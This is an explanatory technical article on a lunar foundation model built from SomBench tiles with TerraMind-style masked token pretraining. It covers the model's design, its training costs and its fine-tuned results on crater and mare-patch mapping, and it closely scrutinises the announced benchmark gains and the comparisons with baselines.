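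SomBench looks larger than it is because the program stores new copies of the gravity, mineral and temperature maps each time another image shows the same ground. Patil and colleagues describe SomBench, at 42.5 terabytes, as more than 150 times as large as Moonstone, a lunar dataset of 281 gigabytes. Much of that difference consists of copies, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much more there is to learn from SomBench. The researchers advise users who calculate statistics for a region to count each piece of ground once.

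The two lunar papers also give different sizes for the same tiles. Patil and colleagues report 42.48 terabytes, while Fraccaro and colleagues report about 53, including 1.6 for the NAC track. The papers describe different file formats, which could explain the gap. Their counts of NAC images also differ slightly (1,107 and 1,095), although their tile counts match exactly. NASA lists the dataset under a new name, NASA Lunar FM Bench, and describes it as final.

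Two layers with matching corners may not show exactly the same ground. The Moon has only a handful of precisely located reference points, the reflectors that missions left on the surface, and even carefully aligned maps can disagree by tens of metres. An error of 30 metres is less than a third of a pixel in a WAC image but 30 pixels in a NAC image. Fraccaro and colleagues had to move some outlines of volcanic patches by hand because the NAC images beneath them were out of place.

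The coarse maps also contribute much less to the NAC tiles. One original gravity pixel covers the area of about 1,500 tiles, so neighbouring tiles have almost the same gravity value, which can't help a model tell one small crater from another. At that scale, almost all the useful detail comes from the camera and the 3-metre elevation maps, and those come from about 1,100 of the nearly three million NAC images in the archive.

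## Designing and training the lunar model

Like Prithvi, the lunar model learns by predicting hidden parts of its input, but it predicts codes that stand for small squares of an image rather than pixels. Fraccaro and colleagues took this design from TerraMind, an Earth-observation model by IBM and the European Space Agency (ESA), and trained the model from random weights on the SomBench tiles. They adapted the design for the Moon by adding the Sun and camera angles as inputs and training on both sets of tiles at once. Nobody has yet measured how much either change helps.

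### Why TerraMind's design and not Prithvi's

Prithvi's training scores the network on every pixel of the hidden patches. Fraccaro and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on lunar images, where much of the fine detail is noise and most of the contrast comes from the Sun's position. The same crater wall can be white in one image and black in another. If the network predicts the wrong shade, squared error penalises it heavily, even if it gets the crater's shape right.

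Prithvi also needs the same six bands on one grid in every example, which lunar tiles can't provide. Its error rose when Szwarcman and colleagues added radar in their forest test. TerraMind already has a separate input layer for each kind of measurement, and its training regularly leaves out whole layers. IBM Research says the team chose TerraMind because it can combine different data types and resolutions and fill in missing or noisy values.

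The project had settled on part of this approach by 2025. Soma, the earlier version that Zadrozny and Wittmann presented, also predicted masked tokens across several kinds of measurement.

Fraccaro and colleagues reused TerraMind's design but none of its trained weights, and they don't explain why. One likely reason is that the two models' inputs have little in common. TerraMind learned from vegetation and land-use maps, which have no lunar counterpart, and its codes for optical images represent fields, forests and cities. But hills cast shadows on both the Earth and the Moon, so TerraMind's weights might still have been a better starting point than random ones.

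### How TerraMind performed on Earth

Jakubik, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained TerraMind on nine million sets of aligned layers, each covering a square about 2.6 kilometres wide. Each set includes optical images, radar, elevation, land use, a vegetation index and the location. The method largely follows *4M* (2023), which converts every kind of input into tokens and trains one network to predict some tokens from others. TerraMind also takes in raw pixels, because converting them to tokens loses fine detail.

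Training the base version took 12 days on 32 A100 processors, or 9,216 processor-hours. The paper's main text gives six days, but only the 12 days given in its supplement match the processor-hour figure. Including trial runs, the project used about 30,000 processor-hours.

The larger TerraMind averaged 59.6% on nine of the 11 PANGAEA tasks, compared with 57.6% for the U-Net. Jakubik, Yang and colleagues left out the other two tasks because they could not reproduce the published results. The U-Net still won five of the nine. TerraMind's higher average depended on marine pollution, where it led by 21 points. Without that task, the U-Net would be slightly ahead, at 57.9% to 57.6%. According to IBM and ESA's web page for the project, *TerraMind*, ESA ran the test, so it was not independent.

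TerraMind benefits from combining instruments, which is the better argument for using it on the Moon. On crops in South Sudan, the base version scored 24.5% with radar alone, 50.9% with optical images alone and 55.8% with both. The gain was smaller on floods, from 89.6% with optical images to 90.6% with both, and there was almost no gain on French crops.

### Turning image squares into codes

The lunar model has nine image-like layers, and each has its own tokenizer, a network that converts squares of 16 by 16 pixels into codes. Fraccaro and colleagues trained these nine networks first.

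Take a square from a visible-light WAC image. It is 1.6 kilometres wide and contains 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 numbers, one for each pixel in each of the five bands. The tokenizer reduces them to just five numbers. It then rounds the first three to one of eight levels each, the fourth to one of six, and the fifth to one of five. The number of possible combinations is

8 × 8 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 15,360

Each combination has its own code. If the five levels are 3, 7, 0, 2 and 4, counting from zero, one standard way to number them gives

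3 + (7 × 8) + (0 × 64) + (2 × 512) + (4 × 3,072) = 13,371

This rounding method, called finite scalar quantization, is simpler to train than the older method, which also requires the network to learn a list of typical patches. Jakubik, Yang and colleagues compared the two on Earth images and found them equally accurate, but finite scalar quantization was more stable.

During training, a second network, a diffusion model, learns to rebuild the original image from the codes by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The training program compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel, and also compares how a small network trained on everyday photographs responds to each. The second comparison rewards rebuilt images that look like the original even when individual pixels differ.

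One code can't preserve everything in 1,280 numbers. Jakubik, Yang and colleagues accept this loss because they want similar patches to get the same code. When they doubled the number of possible codes to about 32,000, the rebuilt images had more visible faults. In another trial, they averaged the tokenizer's weights over time, and bridges disappeared from the rebuilt images of rivers.

On the Moon, the same loss of detail could affect craters only a few pixels wide, which may not change a patch's code. The raw pixels in the input make up for some of this, but the model never has to predict anything finer than a code. The codes also vary with lighting, because a tokenizer must give a sunlit slope and a shadowed one different codes to rebuild the image.

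### Which layers enter as images

SomBench stores most layers close to their original resolution. For pretraining, Fraccaro and colleagues resampled the image-like layers to the camera image's grid and cut 256 × 256 pixel pieces from the corners of each tile. Each piece is a quarter of a tile, and each of its layers becomes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens.

| | WAC tiles | NAC tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a 256-pixel piece | 25.6 km | 256 m |
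| Image-like layers | Visible, ultraviolet, elevation, slope, aspect | Greyscale image, elevation, slope, aspect |
| Image tokens per piece | 5 × 256 = 1,280 | 4 × 256 = 1,024 |
| Sun, camera and location values | 8 | 8 |
| Averages from other maps | Up to 28 | Up to 28 |

The program reduces each thermal, gravity and mineral map to a single average per tile, sorts that average into an interval, and turns the interval's name into a token. It treats coordinates the same way, so a longitude of 87.49° becomes a token for "between 87.25° and 87.50°". At the lunar equator, this interval spans about 7.6 kilometres.

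Averaging loses almost nothing for a NAC tile, because most of these maps have only one or a few pixels in a square 512 metres wide. It can lose a lot for a WAC tile, where the map of rock abundance has 213 × 213 = 45,369 pixels and the model receives only their average. The model can learn from this that a region is rocky on average, but not which crater in it has the rocks.

The pretraining images came only from cameras and elevation data, so they didn't show how temperature varies within a tile. The model would have to learn this in fine-tuning, which limits one use that IBM Research proposes, making a more detailed heat map of the Moon. Several of the 28 averages, such as hydrogen and ice depth, exist only near the poles, so most tiles have fewer.

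#### Whether the model used radar

Patil and colleagues included two radar layers in SomBench, but the lunar model's paper is inconsistent about whether pretraining used them. One table marks radar as a layer that enters as an average, but another, which lists each average, omits it. The text gives the number of averages as 28, already fewer than the 29 different ones in the second table, so adding radar would widen the discrepancy.

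The second table also omits Kaguya's main mineral maps and the map of permanent shadow, although the first marks both as used. Fraccaro and colleagues describe extending the model to the full set of layers as future work, which fits the shorter second table better. The model therefore probably did not learn from radar. The training configuration released with the weights should show which layers it used.

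### Choosing what to show and what to hide

The Earth models hid a fixed 75% of their patches. The lunar model's training program instead draws a new division for every step. It sets one budget of tokens for the input and another for the targets, the tokens the model must predict. It then divides each budget among the available kinds of data, using shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to 1:

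*f*(*p* | *α*) = [1 / *B*(*α*)] × ∏ *p*ₘ^(*α*ₘ − 1), where every *p*ₘ ≥ 0 and Σ *p*ₘ = 1

Here *p*ₘ is the share for one kind of data, such as elevation, and *M* is the number of kinds available in that tile. The constant *B*(*α*) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The values of *α* control how even the shares are. When *α* is small, nearly all the tokens come from one kind of data. When it is very large, each kind gets about the same number. At *α* = 1, every possible division is equally likely. *MultiMAE* (2022), an earlier model for everyday images, used *α* = 1, which gave the best result on one of its two tests and nearly the best on the other. Fraccaro and colleagues don't give their own values in the paper.

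Suppose the input budget is 100 tokens and the draw assigns 60% to the visible image, 39.7% to elevation and 0.3% to slope. After rounding, the model gets 60 tokens from the image, 40 from elevation and none from slope. The target budget is drawn separately and might go mostly to slope, in which case the model has to predict slope from the image and elevation. At another step, it might have to predict one part of an image from the rest, as Prithvi does.

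Because whole layers often drop out in this way, the model learns to handle incomplete input. *4M* notes that a smaller input budget, with fewer visible tokens, makes the task harder but reduces computation.

#### Scoring the prediction

For every target, the model assigns a probability to each of the 15,360 codes. Cross-entropy scores the prediction by the probability the model gave to the correct code:

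loss = −(1 / *T*) × Σ ln *p*(correct code)

where *T* is the number of targets and the sum runs over all of them. A model that guesses evenly among all the codes has a loss of ln 15,360 = 9.64. One that gives the correct code a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and certainty in the correct code gives 0.

Assigning probabilities to codes also avoids the blending that squared error encourages. If a hidden patch is equally likely to be in sunlight or in shadow, the lunar model can give the code for each a probability of one half instead of predicting grey.

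TerraMind's results suggest that some layers are much harder to predict than others. After training, the base version's loss was 2.19 for elevation, 5.67 for optical images and 7.84 for one type of radar image. A loss of 2.19 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about nine codes, and 7.84 to guessing among about 2,500. Radar images contain a lot of random speckle, which no model can predict. Fraccaro and colleagues give no such figures for the lunar layers.

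### Adding the Sun and camera angles

The first lunar addition is a list of eight values for each tile: the four Sun and camera angles from SomBench's catalogue, and the latitude and longitude of both the tile's centre and the point directly beneath the Sun.

Without these values, the model would have to infer the Sun's position from the shadows before it could predict how a hidden slope looks. Fraccaro and colleagues consider this wasteful because the mission records already contain the Sun's position. Given these values, the model can use more of its capacity to learn about the ground.

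The lighting values enter as tokens beside the image patches, and the training program can hide them like any other input. The model is therefore also trained on the reverse task, predicting the lighting from the image. It should then be usable on images without complete lighting records, though probably with some loss of accuracy.

### Training at both scales together

The second addition is training on WAC and NAC tiles in the same run. At each step, each of the 16 processors picks a batch of either WAC or NAC tiles. The program averages the adjustments computed from all 16 batches and applies the result to one shared set of weights. If each processor picks either kind with equal probability, all 16 will pick the same kind only about once in 33,000 steps, so nearly every step adjusts the weights for both scales.

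The lunar model handles both regional maps and close-ups, rather than leaving each to a separate model. A single model is easier to maintain, and what it learns about craters at one scale may help at the other, since large and small craters have similar shapes. But because both tasks share the same weights, the model may do worse at each than two separate models would.

Fraccaro and colleagues also want the model to learn how regional context and fine detail constrain each other, but their training set-up gives it little opportunity to do so. No training example contains both a regional WAC image and a close-up NAC image. The closest is a NAC tile with its list of regional averages. The two scales also have separate tokenizers and image input layers, and share only the main network.

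### Changing the patch size

Patches 16 pixels wide suit large craters better than small ones, since a crater 10 pixels across would fit inside a single patch. The lunar model therefore uses a method called FlexiViT, which allows the patch size to change. The input layer applies a grid of learned weights to the pixels of each patch, and FlexiViT resizes that grid much as a program resizes a picture. Users can then fine-tune the model with smaller patches without repeating the pretraining.

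Fraccaro and colleagues used patches 8 pixels wide in their own tests. These divide a 256 × 256-pixel image into 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens, whereas patches 16 pixels wide would give 256. Smaller patches preserve more detail about position, but comparing every token with every other then takes 16 times as much work.

### Three days of training

The main network has an encoder and a decoder with 12 layers each and represents every token as a list of 768 numbers. A standard encoder of this size has about 86 million weights, fewer than the first Prithvi and about a quarter as many as Surya.

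Fraccaro and colleagues trained it on 16 H100 processors for 150,000 steps, with 1,536 tiles per step. The final run took about 1,100 processor-hours:

1,100 / 16 ≈ 69 hours, or just under three days

In that time the program processed

150,000 × 1,536 = 230.4 million examples

The training zones contain about 1.5 million tiles, so this is roughly 153 passes over the data. Each example is a quarter of a tile, so if the program used the four corners equally, it showed the model each quarter about 38 times, with different parts hidden each time.

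Those repeats add less variety than you might expect from their number, because dozens of WAC tiles may show the same ground and the NAC tiles cover less than 1% of the Moon.

The run was short compared with those of the Earth models. The largest Prithvi-EO-2.0 took about 58,000 processor-hours, more than 50 times the lunar model's 1,100, although the processors may have differed. The 1,100 hours also exclude the trial runs and the training of the nine tokenizers. Fraccaro and colleagues trained the tokenizers on 4 to 20 processors each, for 30 to 100 passes over the data, but don't say how long this took. The team then converted all the images to codes before the main run, so that work did not have to be repeated at every step.

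### What the model generates

A model trained this way can also produce whole layers. A user supplies one layer, the model predicts all the codes of a second, and the second layer's tokenizer turns those codes back into an image. The model produces several layers one at a time, adding each result to its input. This keeps the layers consistent with one another, but an early mistake carries over into the later ones.

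Fraccaro and colleagues used this to check what the model had learned. They show selected examples without scores and warn that the generated layers are not fit for scientific use.

The easiest check was to generate slope and aspect from elevation. The generated maps closely matched the true ones at both scales, including crater rims and the direction of ridges. This shows that the model learned how both layers depend on elevation, though this relationship is simple enough for a short formula to calculate them exactly.

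A harder trial tested the added Sun angles. The team gave the model elevation data for one place with two sets of lighting data, and had it generate the visible image for each. The result looked much like the real photograph when the Sun was fairly low. When the Sun was close to the horizon, the result did not match the photograph pixel by pixel, but the shadows fell in the direction implied by the Sun's position. The model appears to use the angles, although this is a single example from one place.

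In the hardest trial, the model had to produce all the other layers from one visible image. It often put craters and ridges in the right places but at the wrong overall height. Some averages, such as those for gravity and roughness, were close to the true values, while others were less accurate. Latitude and longitude were frequently wrong by tens of degrees (ten degrees of latitude on the Moon is about 300 kilometres).

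These errors are unsurprising, because a crater looks much the same from above whether its floor is 2,000 metres above or below the reference level, and many plains in different parts of the Moon look alike. Fraccaro and colleagues conclude that the model learned local structure but has no direct way to work out where a place is on the globe. They think fine-tuning could teach it to do this, but they have not tried.

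TerraMind has the same weakness on Earth. When it generated elevation maps from optical images, they had the right structure but an average height error of 216 metres. Some of that error probably comes from the tokenizer. When Jakubik, Yang and colleagues used the tokenizer alone to encode and rebuild real elevation maps, the average error was 171 metres, though they may have used different test images. The lunar tokenizers could cause a similar error, but Fraccaro and colleagues don't report how accurately theirs rebuild elevation.

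TerraMind's location predictions suggest another explanation for the wrong coordinates. Given an image from an unfamiliar place, TerraMind tended to output the location of a similar-looking place in its training data. The most similar place was often nearby on Earth, but it could be much farther away on the Moon, where Patil and colleagues kept whole zones out of training.

The model could still be used for tasks such as finding craters, where local shape matters more than absolute height. It would need further training and testing before it was suitable for working out a spacecraft's position from an image or measuring elevation.

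### The missing experiments

Live Science's *Powerful new AI model will map the moon's surface in more detail* reports that the lighting data lets the model recognise terrain "rather than getting tricked by shadows", which is the intention, but nobody has shown that it works. Fraccaro and colleagues show that this kind of training can include both the Sun and camera angles and joint training, but they acknowledge that they have yet to run the experiments that would separate the effect of either addition from the effect of lunar pretraining as a whole.

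The missing experiments are ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a design and retrain the model. One would leave out the eight lighting, camera and location values. Another would train separate models on WAC and NAC tiles and compare each with the joint model at its own scale. On the same 16 processors, the first would take about three days, and the second nearly six if each single-scale model got a full run of 1,100 processor-hours.

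Another test would need no new training. The released model accepts incomplete input, so researchers could withhold the Sun angles and measure how much worse it predicts the codes of visible images. That would show how much the model relies on the angles, but not whether training with them helped it learn more about the ground.

Fraccaro and colleagues trained a control from random weights to measure what pretraining adds overall. Their other comparison models learned from everyday photographs or started from random weights. They did not include TerraMind with its Earth-trained weights, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires lunar data and how much would come from any large set of aligned satellite images. They also did not train a Prithvi-style model on the same tiles, so they did not test their main reason for choosing TerraMind, which was that predicting codes suits the Moon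 better than predicting pixels.

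## Adapting the lunar model to map craters and volcanic patches

Fraccaro and colleagues fine-tuned the lunar model to find craters in WAC images, find craters in NAC images, and outline irregular mare patches. The model clearly outperformed networks pretrained on everyday photographs at finding craters in WAC images, and roughly matched the best of them on the other two tasks. Finding craters in NAC images matters more to NASA than finding them in WAC images, because the agency's priority is the small craters that no catalogue lists yet.

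### From labelled tiles to a crater detector

All three tests used TerraTorch, an open-source toolkit for adapting foundation models to satellite, weather and climate data. As described in *TerraTorch* (2025), the paper that introduced it, the toolkit combines a pretrained network with any of several output networks, called heads. Users describe the combination in a configuration file and start training from the command line or a notebook, according to a copy of the project's code page on Ecosyste.ms. For the Moon, Fraccaro's team added a module that loads the SomBench test sets, resizes the model's patches, and accepts kinds of input absent from pretraining.

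In the WAC crater task, for example, the labels come from the Robbins catalogue of 2,033,574 lunar craters, which people compiled by searching the whole Moon repeatedly. The catalogue is meant to be nearly complete for craters more than 1 to 2 kilometres wide. Patil and colleagues took 1,000 WAC tiles from the test zones, kept out of pretraining. They chose images with the Sun 60° to 80° from overhead, when shadows make crater rims easier to see. A program then drew a box around every listed crater. They used 800 tiles for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, with about 114 craters per tile. The median box is about 16.5 pixels, or 1.65 kilometres, wide.

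Fraccaro's team next attached a head to the encoder, using Faster R-CNN, a standard detection network. It lays candidate boxes of several sizes over the image, keeps those likely to contain an object, adjusts their edges, and gives each a confidence score. Because the network needs both coarse and fine information, the team fed it the output of four of the encoder's 12 layers, resized to four levels of detail. They allowed up to 600 detections per tile because lunar craters are so crowded.

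The training program processes the tiles four at a time, flipping and rotating them at random for variety. It makes at most 100 passes through the data and stops early if the validation score has not improved for 15 passes. It then runs the model on the test tiles, using the weights with the best validation score.

The team repeated every run with five random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights of the new head and the order of the tiles. The spread of the five scores measures how much these choices affect the result.

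### Full fine-tuning, LoRA or fixed weights

Before training, the user also has to choose which weights to update. Full fine-tuning updates the whole network. Freezing the encoder limits training to the new parts. LoRA also keeps the encoder frozen, but trains small matrices added inside it along with the new parts.

Take one layer that turns a list of 768 numbers, *x*, into another list of 768 numbers, *y*. It does this by multiplying *x* by a matrix *W*, which has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. LoRA adds a second path beside it:

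*y* = *Wx* + (*α* / *r*) × *BAx*

Here *A* is a matrix of *r* × 768 weights, *B* is a matrix of 768 × *r* weights, and *r* is called the rank. Fraccaro's team used a rank of 16, so the added weights number

(16 × 768) + (768 × 16) = 24,576

or 4.2% of the original layer. They set *α* to 32, which doubles the output of the added path. In the standard method *B* starts as all zeros, so the first training step begins from exactly the pretrained model.

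*A* reduces the 768 input numbers to 16, and *B* expands those 16 back to 768. LoRA can therefore change the layer's response to only 16 combinations of its inputs. This limits how much training can change what the model learned in pretraining, which helps when there are few labels but is a disadvantage when the new task is very different.

LoRA at rank 16 adds 2.6% more weights to the encoder's wider layers, which have 768 × 3,072 weights each, and about 3% across a standard encoder of this size. IBM Research says that LoRA left 90% of the base model's weights frozen, but the method described in the paper freezes all the encoder's original weights. IBM Research may be counting the new head among the trained weights.

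LoRA saves memory during training, and each new task needs only a small file of added weights plus its head. It saves less computing time, because every tile still passes through the whole encoder.

### Scoring a crater detector

A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box reaches a set threshold. Suppose a crater's box is 16 pixels square, and the model draws a box of the same size two pixels too far right and two too low. The boxes share 14 × 14 = 196 pixels and together cover 2 × 256 − 196 = 316, so the IoU is 196 / 316 = 0.62. The predicted box is therefore correct at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.75.

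Average precision (AP) combines two things at a given threshold. Precision, *p*, is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall, *r*, is the share of the labelled craters it has found. As the model accepts less confident boxes, recall rises and precision usually falls. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

AP = ∫ *p*(*r*) d*r*, from *r* = 0 to *r* = 1

A perfect detector scores 1. AP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.50 and AP@75 a threshold of 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over ten thresholds:

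mAP = (AP@50 + AP@55 + … + AP@95) / 10

Because the highest thresholds demand almost perfect boxes, mAP is low for small objects even when the detector finds most of them.

### Craters at 100 metres per pixel

The baselines included six networks pretrained on photographs. The best of the six on this task was SwinV2-B, which Engadget's *NASA and IBM made an AI model for exploring the Moon* identifies as a Microsoft system. Fraccaro's team trained every model on all 800 tiles and again on half of them. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five seeds.

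| Model | mAP, half the tiles | mAP, all tiles | AP@75, half the tiles | AP@75, all tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.231 ± 0.003 | 0.242 ± 0.005 | 0.186 | 0.203 |
| Random-start control | 0.220 ± 0.003 | 0.229 ± 0.004 | 0.178 | 0.189 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.254 ± 0.002 | 0.254 ± 0.003 | 0.221 | 0.217 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.254 ± 0.001 | 0.258 ± 0.002 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
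| Lunar model, frozen | 0.162 ± 0.003 | 0.187 ± 0.002 | 0.108 | 0.132 |

This is the lunar model's best mapping result. Trained on 400 tiles, the model beat SwinV2-B trained on 800 by several times the spread between runs. Pretraining also helped more than adding labeled tiles. It raised the control's 400-tile score from 0.220 to 0.254, while doubling the tiles raised it only to 0.229.

Half the training set still contains about 46,000 labelled craters. On Earth, Prithvi's advantage was often largest when researchers kept only 1% to 10% of the labels. Nobody has yet reported a crater test with so small a share of the labels for the lunar model, so a scientist with a few hundred labelled craters can't assume the same advantage.

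Adding the second 400 tiles did not improve the score from full fine-tuning, so something other than the number of labels may be limiting it. One possible cause is the catalogue, which is not meant to be complete for craters as small as 800 metres wide, even though they span 8 pixels in a WAC image and are large enough to see. If the model finds a crater missing from the catalogue, that detection counts as a false alarm.

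The division into training and test tiles may also inflate every model's score. All 1,000 tiles come from the zones held out of pretraining, which make up roughly a tenth of the Moon. The tiles would cover about two-thirds of that area if none overlapped. Fraccaro and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 800 training tiles geographically apart from the 100 test tiles. If they split the tiles at random, some craters probably appear in both sets. That would affect the scores more than the comparison between models.

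None of the baselines was built for craters. Fraccaro's team cites specialised detectors, including one that sharpens the image before searching it, but did not run them on these tiles. *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026) starts from another general model, the object-finding model OWLv2, and fine-tunes it on lunar images. The WAC result is good evidence that the lunar model is a better starting point than a photograph-trained network in the same set-up, but it doesn't establish which crater detector is best.

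### Craters at 1 metre per pixel

The SomBench team had no catalogue of small craters to draw on, so it made its own labels at six of the ten sites that the orbiter had photographed repeatedly. Annotators looked at each image alongside its elevation map and drew circles around the craters. They went over every study area twice, and a program merged the duplicates. Some tiles have labels for craters of every size, while others have them only for craters at least 10 metres wide. Patil and colleagues warn users to allow for this, because a model would otherwise lose points for correctly finding a 5-metre crater in a tile where only the larger ones are labelled.

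The best photograph-trained network, SwinV2-B, had an mAP of 0.155 ± 0.009, about the same as the best version of the lunar model, which used LoRA and had 0.154 ± 0.010. Full fine-tuning reached 0.146 ± 0.026, the frozen encoder 0.130 ± 0.004 and the random-start control 0.127 ± 0.015. Lunar pretraining probably helped here too, but no more than pretraining on photographs did.

All the scores are low. The craters are dense and often close to the smallest size the image can show, and some sites were labelled at 5 metres per pixel, where the images are visibly blurred. To illustrate what a working detector could do, IBM Research shows an image in which the model has picked out a new crater, made by a crashed SpaceX rocket, among those already on record. This single selected example doesn't show how many new craters the model would miss.

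#### Two sizes for one test set

The two lunar papers describe this test set differently.

| | Model paper (Fraccaro and colleagues) | Dataset paper (Patil and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 766 | 408 |
| Training / validation / test | 645 / 59 / 62 | 289 / 56 / 63 |
| Crater labels | 97,104 | 57,611 |

The model paper's training set is more than twice the size of the other paper's, which is too large a difference to be a rounding or counting error. Yet both papers report the same scores for SwinV2-B and ResNet-50, down to the fourth decimal place and including the spreads. Two different training sets would almost never produce identical results. Most likely, both papers report the same runs and one of them describes another version of the data. Anyone who trains a new model on the released tiles should therefore rerun SwinV2-B on them before comparing scores.

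#### Whether the model had seen the sites before

The lunar model was probably pretrained on images of most of these sites, though without the crater labels. Some of its NAC tiles came from the same ten photographed sites. Patil and colleagues say that any test tiles drawn from the pretraining data come from the held-out zones, but they specifically confirm this only for the WAC craters.

Their site names include coordinates, which put the six crater sites in six different map zones. With about 80% of zones assigned to training at random, an average of 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 of the six sites would be in training zones. The chance that none of them is would be

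0.2⁶ = 0.000064

or about 1 in 16,000. This estimate would be wrong if the team had deliberately held these zones back. The dataset's catalogue lists the split for every tile, so users can check. Familiarity with the ground would have favoured the lunar model over the photograph-trained networks, and it still only drew level.

### Irregular mare patches

The maria are the Moon's dark lava plains. Irregular mare patches are small areas within them where smooth mounds stand among lower, rougher ground. They range from tens of metres to about 5 kilometres wide, and their edges are often faint.

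The patches' age bears on how long the Moon stayed volcanically active. Scientists usually estimate the age of lunar ground by counting craters, since older surfaces have had more time to collect them. The patches have very few craters, which suggests that some formed within the last 100 million years, whereas lunar volcanism is thought to have died down about a billion years ago. But the patches may instead be old and made of porous, foamy lava, in which impacts leave smaller craters than in solid rock, making the low counts misleading. Michael Barker, who co-led the lunar project, told IBM Research that the ages remain "a matter of great debate" and that knowing more about the patches' distribution and properties would help settle it.

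The dataset came from a published catalogue of 2,623 outlines of volcanic patches. The team excluded about 100 that did not fit in a tile 256 metres wide, so the largest patches are missing. The final set has 130 tiles: 100 for training, 20 for validation and only 10 for testing. For this task, the model marks each pixel as patch or background, and the score is the IoU for the patch class. Most of the networks used a U-Net decoder as the head instead of Faster R-CNN.

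| Model | IoU |
|---|---|
| Lunar model, frozen | 0.571 ± 0.011 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.569 ± 0.011 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B (photographs) | 0.569 ± 0.018 |
| DaViT-B (photographs) | 0.562 ± 0.006 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.559 ± 0.014 |
| SwinV2-B (photographs) | 0.556 ± 0.016 |
| Random-start control | 0.314 ± 0.075 |

The control scored far below the rest, which suggests that a network of this size needs some kind of pretraining when it has only 100 training tiles. Whether that pretraining used lunar tiles or everyday photographs doesn't seem to matter much, because three of the photograph-trained networks scored within 0.016 of the top score.

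The lunar model tends to draw slightly larger patches than the baselines. In one example from Fraccaro and colleagues, this let it detect areas that the baselines missed, but they note that it may also produce more false positives. This matters for research on the patches' ages because including ordinary ground in the outline would change the crater count.

### What the announced percentages rest on

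IBM announced three results against SwinV2-B: a lead of "nearly 19%" on WAC craters, comparable accuracy on NAC craters, and a 3% lead on volcanic patches. The size of each gap can be compared with the luck in training by dividing it by its standard error:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 5]

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two models' average scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the spreads of their scores, and 5 is the number of runs per model. With that many runs, a *t* above about 2.3 or below about −2.3 would occur by luck less than 5% of the time.

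| Test | Test tiles | Lunar model | SwinV2-B | Relative gain | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAC craters, half the tiles, AP@75 | 100 | 0.2213 | 0.1862 | 18.9% | 16 |
| WAC craters, half the tiles, mAP | 100 | 0.2541 | 0.2313 | 9.9% | 16 |
| NAC craters, mAP (LoRA) | 62 or 63 | 0.1543 | 0.1552 | −0.6% | −0.2 |
| Volcanic patches, IoU (frozen) | 10 | 0.5709 | 0.5555 | 2.8% | 1.8 |

The model does lead in crater detection, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. The announced gain of "nearly 19%" matches AP@75, which requires predicted boxes to fit the labeled craters closely. The gain is about 10% by mAP, which the team used to select its models, and 4% by AP@50. Neither the main text of the press release nor the IBM Research post names the measure.

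IBM's statement that the lunar model leads by 19% "using just half the training data" could also be misread to mean that SwinV2-B had all of it. The lead is 19% only when both models train on half the tiles. When the lunar model trains on half and SwinV2-B trains on all of them, the lead is 5% by mAP and 9% by AP@75.

The 3% lead on volcanic patches could be due to chance, and it comes from the frozen version of the model. IBM Research introduces its results by saying that the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, but the LoRA version led SwinV2-B by only 0.7% on this task. ConvNeXtV2-B was a stronger baseline than SwinV2-B, and the best lunar version led it by 0.4%.

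The *t* value accounts only for chance variation in training. The choice of the ten test tiles is probably a larger source of chance variation. If each tile counts equally, a change of 0.15 in one tile's score would move the average by 0.015, as much as the whole gap.

IBM says the lunar model matches SwinV2-B on small craters and volcanic patches with "greater efficiency and lower fine-tuning costs". LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but Fraccaro and colleagues report no fine-tuning times or costs, and they used LoRA only on their own model. LoRA also works on SwinV2-B, and until someone tries it there, there is no evidence that the lunar model costs less to fine-tune.

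### The unequal training recipes

Fraccaro's team gave its own model a more careful training recipe than it gave the baselines. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. For the fully fine-tuned lunar model, the team used layer-wise decay, which gives the earliest layers the smallest steps. In its usual form, the rate for layer *l* of a 12-layer encoder is

rate(*l*) = base rate × *d*^(12 − *l*)

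For craters, the base learning rate was 0.00005 and the decay *d* was 0.65, so the last layer trained at the full rate and the first at 0.65¹¹ of it, or less than 1%. The lower rates protect the general patterns that early layers pick up in pretraining. The photograph-trained networks used a rate of 0.0001 in every layer, so the rate in their first layers was more than 200 times that in the lunar model's first layer. The lunar model also trained with some of its layers skipped at random, a common protection against overfitting. For volcanic patches, its head had three times the learning rate of the baselines' heads.

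The team says it deliberately chose different recipes. Layer-wise decay was meant to keep the pretrained weights from drifting in the first few passes, and the baselines got values common in the literature for their type. A flat rate makes sense for the random-start control, which had no pretrained weights to protect, but the photograph-trained networks did have them. One of these networks, a ViT-B, had learned by reconstructing masked photographs. Fraccaro and colleagues describe the lunar recipe as the standard one for exactly that kind of network, yet they trained the ViT-B at the flat rate.

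This makes it harder to say how much of the WAC crater lead comes from lunar pretraining. A better fine-tuning recipe for the baselines might close some of the 10% gap, but this has not been measured. Fine-tuning SwinV2-B with layer-wise learning rates and the lunar model with a flat rate, using the same 800 tiles and five seeds, would test this with little compute compared with pretraining. A fairer recipe could also put the baselines ahead on the other two tasks, where the lunar model only tied.

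### Which adaptation to try first

LoRA is the best first choice for a new mapping task, as Fraccaro and colleagues recommend. On both kinds of crater, it matched or beat every other version of the lunar model, and its scores varied less between runs than those of full fine-tuning. On volcanic patches, it trailed the frozen version by about as much as scores vary between runs. The team suggests full fine-tuning when there are very few labels, but the patch results hardly support this, since full fine-tuning led LoRA by less than the variation between runs. The ice test provides stronger evidence for their suggestion.

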